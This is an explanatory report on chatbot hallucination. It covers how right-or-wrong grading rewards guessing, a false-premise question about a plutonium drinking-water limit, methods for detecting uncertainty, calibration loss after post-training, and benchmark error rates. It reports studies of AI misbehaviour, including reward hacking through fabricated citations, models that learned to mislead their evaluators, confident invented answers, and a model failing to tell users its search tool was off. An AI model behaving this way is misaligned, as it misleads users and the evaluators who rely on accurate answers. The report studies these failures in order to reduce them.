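|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 |

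o4-mini scores slightly higher if only right answers count, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. An accuracy score can therefore completely hide a large difference in error rates. The comparison does not show that grading caused o4-mini to guess, since the two models differ in other ways. Even the more cautious model was wrong more than half the time when it answered.

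Right-or-wrong grading is very common. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains an invented claim. In several of the ten, a language model does the grading, and it may accept a convincing wrong answer.

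Test scores influence models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and the version they release. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models to see how this use of scores could discourage it. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the results without and with this check. The shares of wrong answers are differences between published scores, so rounding may shift them by a point.

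| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer that cared only about ranking high on an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out.

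Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule, including the penalty for a mistake, to each question. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. The check improved all four scores when the stated penalty was 1. It also did so when the instructions said that mistakes carried no penalty, because the models then used their two attempts to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise found that announcing a reward for abstention had the strongest effect of the prompt changes they tried.

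But stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. Under penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. To follow the rule, a model also has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

### Limits that do not exist

A nonexistent limit is a harder case than a rare fact. The theorem about facts seen once assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, with "I don't know" as the only other valid reply. That is true of an obscure birthday but not of the plutonium question, where the correct reply is to reject the assumption that plutonium has its own limit. The more general inequality can still cover this case, since V, the set of valid replies, may include the sentence "Plutonium has no separate federal limit". But a model is less likely to learn that sentence than an ordinary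 limit.

One reason is that legal texts seldom list what they leave out. A person who knows that EPA's list of 94 drinking-water regulations is complete can notice that plutonium is missing and conclude that it has no limit of its own. A model that learns to predict the list's text practices on the entries it contains, and none of them mentions plutonium.

More training data also helps less here than usual. A model may learn a rare birthday if enough people write about it, but accurate text can't supply a separate federal limit for plutonium while the law has none. Each additional sentence about another contaminant's limit also strengthens the pattern of a name followed by a number. Text that explains how the alpha limit covers plutonium would help, but it is much rarer than tables of limits.

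A model can be overconfident in a way that a scoring penalty does not correct. The chance that its figure is right equals the chance that the limit exists, multiplied by the chance that the figure is right if the limit exists. Suppose a model puts these at 90% and 85%. Its overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%, so it would answer even at a threshold of 75%, although the true chance is zero because the limit does not exist. A model that never considers whether the limit exists would be even more confident, at 85%.

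A test with right-or-wrong grading could include questions with a false premise, such as one asking for the separate legal limit for plutonium in drinking water, and mark "there is no separate limit" as correct. But if only 2 questions in 100 have a false premise, a model that accepts every premise loses at most 2 points. It may gain more than that by always giving a definite answer to the other 98.

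Even researchers have to work hard to establish that something does not exist. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed 300 questions about scholarly works and court cases that did not exist. A program searched four databases for titles similar to each candidate's and rejected the candidate if it found even a partial match. A second program then compared meanings and rejected candidates that were too close to a real work. In a trial, this check caught all 30 pairs of near-duplicates, but it also rejected three of six pairs of works that were related but different. A chatbot that answers from memory does no such search before it accepts a question's premise.

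### Post-training and the pull towards complete answers

Post-training can add to the problem by making models more willing to supply whatever a user requests. If the people or programs rating a model's answers do not check the facts, they may rate a reply with a precise figure and a section number above one that disputes the question. Wen and colleagues (2024), whose work Naboulsi cites, found that models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their human evaluators, although nobody intended this.

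Naboulsi tested whether invented citations could arise in this way, using 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Of these, 300 concerned well-known works, 300 concerned real but obscure ones, and 300 concerned works that do not exist. The main analysis covered twelve versions of openly available models from three model families. Each family included a base model and three later stages of its post-training, so the analysis compared stages of the same model.

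Each version answered every question under four conditions: with no added instructions, with a request for at least two academic citations, with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and with a request for a long answer but no mention of sources. Naboulsi counted an answer as containing a fabrication if at least one of its citations was invented or did not support the claim attached to it.

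In the post-trained versions, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 34% under the plain instructions to 74%. Length alone does not explain the increase, because the share was 28 percentage points higher when the request was for citations than when it was for a long answer. Under the checking procedure that Naboulsi registered in advance, before a later correction, the gap was 13 points. In the base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1% when citations were requested.

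The base models often ignored the instructions and cited nothing, so that fall does not mean they are more honest. The base version of OLMo 2, one of the three families, gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version. Naboulsi later added another base model, which fabricated more when asked for citations, so only the rise in post-trained models holds up.

Across all versions, 32% of answers contained a citation when the models were told to admit uncertainty, compared with 68% under the plain instruction. The models still almost never declined to answer, so they mostly left out their sources without saying that they did not know.

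Fabrication also increased over post-training as a whole, rising from 5% of answers in base models to 57% at the final stage on questions about real but obscure works. Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be steepest for these questions, on the theory that training had taught models to bluff where a bluff was most likely to be rewarded. The increase was about as steep for well-known works and less steep for works that do not exist. The experiment therefore shows that post-trained models fabricate far more than base models do, but not that rewards for convincing answers are the reason.

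A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A model told to give two citations gives two, even if it has to make them up. Naboulsi accepts that this could explain the results, and says that proving the role of rewards would require changing them during training. Another test in the study makes that role plausible but doesn't prove it. A program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed, rated the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time because they contained more citations.

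The measurements have weaknesses too. The first automated check matched human labels in only 46% of a sample, so a language model with web search rechecked the doubtful citations. One person supplied all the human labels. The study tested no commercial chatbots, and its models were much smaller than the leading ones, so its percentages should not be applied to current products.

The result for academic citations still suggests a risk for someone who, as a precaution, asks a chatbot for the plutonium limit "with the exact section of the Code of Federal Regulations". If it also holds for legal section numbers, which Naboulsi did not test, a model answering from memory may invent the section as well as the limit.

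### Objections to the scoring explanation

The weakest step in Kalai and colleagues' account is the one from test scores to model behaviour. They acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and propose that scores affect what developers choose to build. Their experiment with the consistency check shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject a useful safeguard, but they did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and count the invented claims. Naboulsi similarly criticises the account for naming both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes without separating them experimentally, though Naboulsi's own study did not manage to separate them either.

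Developers already have a reason to reduce invented claims, because some tests are designed to detect them. Kalai and colleagues argue that these few tests have little effect when abstaining lowers scores on many accuracy tests. They contrast this with some models' habit of starting replies with "Certainly", which a single test was enough to discourage because dropping the word did not lower scores on other tests. They therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests rather than add more specialised ones.

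Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring will still matter as models improve, because some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is or however well it searches. When a search finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. They add that even a small model can recognise its limits. A small model with no Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little Māori has to work out whether that is enough to answer.

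The researchers' proposed remedy is also open to challenge, because no single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Expanding an abbreviation wrongly does little harm, but giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift could injure people. Kalai and colleagues would therefore state the penalty in the test question and try several values. They concede that ordinary users almost never specify how confident a chatbot should be, so tests without stated penalties are closer to everyday use. A model might learn to guess less only when a question mentions penalties.

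Finally, dividing replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot that presents 15 pCi/L as a separate limit for plutonium makes a smaller mistake than one that invents both a limit of 3.2 pCi/L and a section of the regulations to support it, but both would lose the same number of points. The reply "I can't find a separate limit, though a general limit on alpha radiation may apply" would be true and useful, but a strict grader might count it as an abstention and give it no credit.

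## Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A model can only partly tell when it is guessing. A guess often leaves signs that researchers can measure, such as the model assigning a low probability to the number in its answer or giving a different number each time someone asks. These signs are least reliable when a model gives the same false answer every time. Even when the signs are clear, the chatbot may still state a figure.

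### The probabilities of the output words

The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is the probability it gave to its own answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Longer texts get lower products simply because they are longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead:

p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens. This average can hide the one token that matters. Suppose an answer giving the plutonium limit as 3.2 picocuries per litre takes 20 tokens. The model gives 19 of them a probability of 99% and gives the token that decides the number 10%. The geometric mean is about 88%, although the number itself had only a one-in-ten chance.

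A model can also look uncertain when it strongly favours one answer, because that answer can be worded in several ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them, so each can look uncertain on its own.

Researchers usually grade a confidence measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that a measure based on the probabilities of exact wordings averaged 0.69. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents false answers with high probabilities, even on questions where the model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

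### The confidence a model states

A user can also ask the chatbot how sure it is. The reply, such as "90% sure", is more generated text and need not match the probabilities behind the original answer. Terven and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models often overstate their confidence and that some ways of asking help more than others. They also cite Lin and colleagues, who showed that further training can teach a model to state useful probabilities in words.

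*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced an early alternative called P(True). The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability the model gives to the token "True", so the model doesn't have to write a percentage. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.70, hardly better than the raw probabilities, though it seemed to improve with model size.

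Either method may leave a false premise untouched, since the model may judge only which figure is likeliest.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model is guessing, its answers to the same question should vary. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test based on this idea. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes the method as generating several responses to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ, for example by counting the runs of words they share. The method doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so it works on a commercial chatbot.

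Farquhar and colleagues' method, *semantic entropy*, compares meanings instead of words. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups.

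In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in a group, and the entropy is

S = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose ten answers to the plutonium question come out as follows.

| Meaning of the answer | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit is 3.2 pCi/L | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| The limit is 15 pCi/L (one answer says 0.555 Bq/L) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| The limit is 0.15 pCi/L | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
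| The limit is 5 pCi/L | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| The limit is 20 pCi/L | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| There is no separate limit | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.70 |

An entropy of 1.70 is high, since ten entirely different answers would give ln 10, or 2.30. A system using this test would warn the user or decline to answer, but it would not identify the correct reply, which appears only once.

Suppose that all ten answers say plutonium has its own federal limit of 15 pCi/L. There is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also score 0, because the calculation compares the answers only with one another and not with the law. It therefore can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. This error is a likely one for a model to repeat, because respectable publications use the phrase "limit for plutonium" as shorthand.

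Nine of the ten answers in the scattered set accept the false premise that a separate limit exists, although the numbers they give vary. If we group the answers by whether they accept that premise, the entropy drops to 0.33.

Grouping can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Overall, though, semantic entropy worked better than the alternatives they tried, with an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. They claimed only that it detects arbitrary errors, and said it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

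Later studies measured how much this exception matters. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) called an error self-consistent if fifteen further samples all meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. It tested several detection methods on four models and two sets of questions. The table gives each method's lowest and highest AUROC. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was tested on a different set of questions from the one used to train it.

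| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Internal probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy's performance fell the most, to about chance or below. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the question was repeated, but they made self-consistent errors about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. So as models grow, their remaining errors may be harder to catch by asking again.

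Estimates of how common such errors are depend on which errors the researchers count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten responses. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.4%, but only among errors to which the model had given a mean probability of at least 95%.

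Stronger models also have this problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on hard science questions, even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from models favouring a position on the list.

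Repeating a question is still a useful check, as Kalai and colleagues' test with two answers per question showed. A second model can help catch the errors that repetition misses, because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues added readings from a second model to their probe, its scores on repeated errors rose to between 0.79 and 0.88. A second model would help less with plutonium if both models had learned from the same misleading shorthand.

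### Activity inside the network

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) therefore proposed using a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. The success of such probes shows that the network contains information about its own uncertainty, but not how that information affects what the chatbot writes.

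Anthropic, the developer of Claude, examined that step in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Its researchers studied *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that features for declining to answer are active by default when someone asks a question, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an unfamiliar name such as "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. They suggested that some invented claims arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model knows little else about it. If the same mechanism applies to substances, the familiar word "plutonium" could suppress the refusal even when the model doesn't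 know the answer to an obscure legal question about it.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Half of the questions were answerable and half were not. They came from three collections. One contained questions that nobody can yet answer, and the other two paired questions with passages that sometimes lacked the information needed to answer them.

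Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and defined a margin:

Δ = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token.

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. The margin also tended to be lower for unanswerable questions (average AUROC 0.81), so the models contained information about whether an answer was available. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

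A network of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between places in the text, and a block that processes each place separately. Their outputs add up, so researchers can calculate how much each part contributes to the margin. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of the most promising parts. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, and then applied pressure to open every gate or to close every gate. They classed a part as promoting an answer if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These parts made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each network. The parts promoting answers tended to come in earlier layers, so those promoting abstention had to reverse a preference for answering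 that had already built up.

The main intervention multiplied the output of one group of parts and left everything else unchanged. The table shows averages over the ten models. Some of these averages were calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Multiplied by | Unanswerable questions answered, with abstention parts amplified | Answerable questions declined, with answer parts amplified |
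|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 26.3% | 0.8% |

Strengthening the answer parts eventually removed nearly all unnecessary abstentions. Strengthening the abstention parts lowered the error rate at first, but at a factor of 1,000 it was back near its starting point in eight of the ten models. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention parts correct the decision but can't guarantee abstention by themselves. But results at extreme factors are weak evidence about how the models normally work, because a part amplified a thousandfold overwhelms almost everything else in the network.

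The moderate factors did not make the models better at choosing when to answer, either. Tripling the abstention parts reduced false answers, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined, from 32.0% to 41.5%. The error rate across answerable and unanswerable questions barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%.

Removing the parts that promote answers switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these parts also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The labels are less strict than they sound, because a part counts as promoting abstention if it raises the margin more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, even if it pushes towards an answer on both.

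The study did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't explain why a model gets Kalai's birthday wrong. The 17 tokens also miss some good replies. In one test, a passage said that many of the Labour Party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asked whose key figures had returned. The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which counted as a failure to abstain even though it corrects the question. "There is no separate limit for plutonium" would count as a failure for the same reason.

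### What post-training does to calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why reinforcement learning can harm calibration, as it did in GPT-4. Suppose that, for each of a large group of questions, a base model gives one answer a total probability of 70% across all its wordings, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering the probability of every wording would improve the model's pretraining score, so pretraining should tend to make that change. The model can make it only if it can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Reinforcement learning and training on human preferences optimise a different score, so they don't push the model to make this correction.

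To test this, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with up to 72 billion parameters. They generated 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. Base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one model family, a version trained only on example answers remained better calibrated than one also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Asking base models to reason step by step on mathematics made them underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a small share of the 50 responses.

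*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training a model on example answers generally weakens its calibration, especially with repetitive examples and longer training.

Huang and colleagues report a much larger effect. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with a mean probability of at least 95%. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors. Confident right answers also increased, but by less. By the paper's counts, the share of confident answers that were wrong rose from between 2.6% and 3.9% in the base models to between 10.5% and 25.6% after post-training. A filter that accepted only confident answers would therefore have worked well on the base models but badly on the chatbots made from them.

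Part of the increase comes from the chat format. Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain text as the base models, without the usual chat markers. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The researchers attribute most of the effect to the changed weights, but their figures do not support this for every model. Without the chat format, about half of the increase remained in Mistral-7B, about a third in Qwen3-8B, and about a seventh in the Llama model.

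They also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy dropped from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. That can't be true of post-trained models in general, since Farquhar and colleagues got their average of 0.79 from chat and instruction-trained models. Huang and colleagues ran their repeated sampling on the confident errors, where such a test should do worst.

Several methods can partly undo the damage. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that raising its *temperature* to 2.5 largely fixed this. Raising the temperature spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens. The researchers called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that this adjustment could not fix. Huang and colleagues changed the training itself by limiting how far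 DPO can push one answer's score above another's. In Mistral-7B this removed up to 850 (35.3%) of the confident errors that ordinary DPO produced, which would leave about 1,560, compared with 97 in the base model. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding right answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, which would make semantic entropy more informative.

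The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence for the repairs, because different groups found the harm in many models, while the repairs are partial or narrowly tested. But the evidence of harm comes mostly from openly available models, and current commercial chatbots may differ. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument also doesn't imply that the harm is unavoidable. A developer that included calibration in the training score would restore the pressure toward calibration that pretraining supplied.

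### Having a signal and acting on it

A chatbot can give an answer even when its network contains a usable sign of uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate classifier on the contributions of the parts they had identified. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models' own decisions therefore did not make full use of the information already in the network.

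Terven and colleagues compared two ways to close this gap in Qwen3-14B. The first was reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for abstaining when it was likely to be wrong, but twelve training runs produced no consistent improvement. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. The selector estimated the chance that a new answer was correct, and the system showed the answer only if this estimate exceeded a threshold.

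On trivia questions, the selector let through 30.9% of answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter based on P(True) let through 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. For every 1,000 questions, either system would show users about 45 wrong answers, but the selector would show about 264 right ones and the filter about 156.

The selector did worse on another set of questions, drawn from real Google searches. It still beat the simpler filter, but it lost more points for wrong answers than it gained for right ones, so a system that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

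## How often do chatbots get facts and official rules wrong?

Chatbots have no single error rate. On AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions that models answer from memory, the three highest-scoring models of autumn 2026 got about 5% to 22% of the questions wrong. Studies of health advice and public services have also found serious errors, though mostly in older or smaller models. None of these tests measured how often chatbots get a numerical legal limit wrong.

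### What an error rate counts

Suppose a chatbot gets C questions right, gets W wrong and declines to answer A. Its error rate could mean any of these:

- W/(C + W + A), the share of all questions that it answers wrongly
- W/(C + W), the share of its answers that are wrong
- W/(W + A), the share of the questions it didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining

These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The table below compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA's short factual questions, without web access. The shares of right and wrong answers come from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects test results, and the other rows are calculated from those shares.

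| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55% | 11% |
| Wrong | 40% | 31% |
| Abstained | 5% | 58% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 42% | 74% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 89% | 35% |

The smaller model, nano, gave fewer wrong answers overall because it declined more than half of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 74% of the time. That is the relevant figure for someone who already has an answer on the screen, since the questions nano declined don't affect them. An organisation planning to offer a chatbot to the public might instead count wrong answers per thousand questions, which would be 310 for nano and 400 for the larger model, gpt-5-thinking. The bottom row measures restraint. gpt-5-thinking answered far more questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead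 of declining.

It also matters whether researchers count whole answers or single claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer containing 20 claims has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of containing at least one error. So one developer could report an error rate of 1% and another a rate of 18% for equally reliable chatbots.

Web search can make an even larger difference. LLM Stats, another site that collects results, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first on SimpleQA, with 97.1% accuracy. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* gives 28.0% for DeepSeek V3.2-Thinking, a closely related model. The most likely explanation is that only the first model could search the web. All 44 results on the LLM Stats page are self-reported, and the site has verified none of them, so its ranking may mix very different test conditions.

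HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's test of health answers for clinicians, awards points for meeting a list of criteria, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, therefore deducts points for length. GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters per answer, and the deduction lowered its score from 57.2 to 51.8. An answer can lose points for leaving out something useful without saying anything false, so neither score is an error rate.

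### Short questions answered from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, used a language model to write the questions from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

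The main result of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 would come first on accuracy alone, with 68% of the questions right.

The published scores are enough to work out how often some of these models were wrong. Fable 5.1's net score is 46, so its wrong answers make up 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the page gives a net score of 54 and a "hallucination rate" of 11%. Artificial Analysis defines that rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. With C and W now as percentages of all questions,

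C − W = 54 and W = 0.11 × (100 − C),

which gives C ≈ 58.6 and W ≈ 4.6. Opus 5.5 earned its 48 at its "max" setting, where its accuracy was no higher than the 66% it reached one setting lower. That limits its wrong answers to about 18%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
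| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

(Carbon's shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, the two models score the same when

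68 − 22L = 58.6 − 4.6L,

or L ≈ 0.54. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Few people would accept that for a legal limit on a radioactive substance.

A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the page, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score. Its net score is 46 or less, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

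The name of this measure is also easy to misread. The Decoder reported that the rate for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, had risen to 50% because the model answered more often when it was uncertain. This does not mean that half of its answers were false. If a model gets 60% of questions right, a hallucination rate of 50% means that it gets half of the remaining 40% wrong, or 20% of all questions.

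Scores have risen quickly. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a best net score of 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with no other model above 16. In April, it listed a highest accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%. Those results came from the older set of questions. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because it lacks the easy questions, so the real improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest.

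Models do not seem to have memorised the answers. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private. A model trained on the published questions should do better on them, but across 86 models the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

The test is still a poor guide to everyday use. Its makers removed questions that models found easy, so a chatbot should make fewer mistakes when people ask about capital cities or famous authors. The test may also overstate chatbots' reliability in one respect, because a question written from a source normally has an answer there, while the plutonium question asks for a limit that no source contains.

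In February 2026, Wizwand listed SimpleQA accuracy of 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 51.3% for GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues' runs gave similar figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. The list doesn't separate wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer, so ERNIE's remaining 26% could be all one, all the other or a mix.

### What developers report about their own models

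OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's factual accuracy on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra's new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. OpenAI says Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially at settings that give the model little time to reason.

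OpenAI warns that the error rates in this test should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations were chosen for their difficulty. The selection could also distort the comparison between models. If two models are equally reliable overall but make different mistakes, and each tends to repeat its own, testing them on conversations where the older one went wrong would make the newer one look much better. Some of Astra's advantage could come from this effect if Sol produced many of the reported errors.

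OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "Internal hallucination benchmark", where lower is better. This appears to be the test that OpenAI describes elsewhere in the announcement as measuring misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as what tools it can use. The score does not mean that 4.2% of Astra's statements about the world are false.

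A chatbot's claims about its capabilities can still affect its factual answers. In another test, OpenAI gave its models tasks that normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. Users who believe a chatbot has looked up the plutonium limit will probably trust its answer more, so not telling them that it couldn't search could be as harmful as giving a false number.

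According to Claimer, a site that collects evidence for public claims, OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. Without the starting rate, this figure doesn't show how often the newer model is wrong. The rate could have fallen from 40% to 19%, or from 2% to just under 1%. Claimer also cautions that results of this kind depend heavily on the choice of questions.

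*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, separates errors from abstentions for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Opus 5.5. On ECLeKTic, a test of factual knowledge in several languages, the model answered 12.1% of questions wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. It answered the other 32.7% correctly, so about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. Its share of wrong answers was still the lowest of the models compared.

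Anthropic also tested how often its models reject a false premise, and of the developers' tests, this is the closest to the plutonium question. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered highly capable, rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder than in earlier system cards, so older scores are not comparable.

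### Public services and health advice

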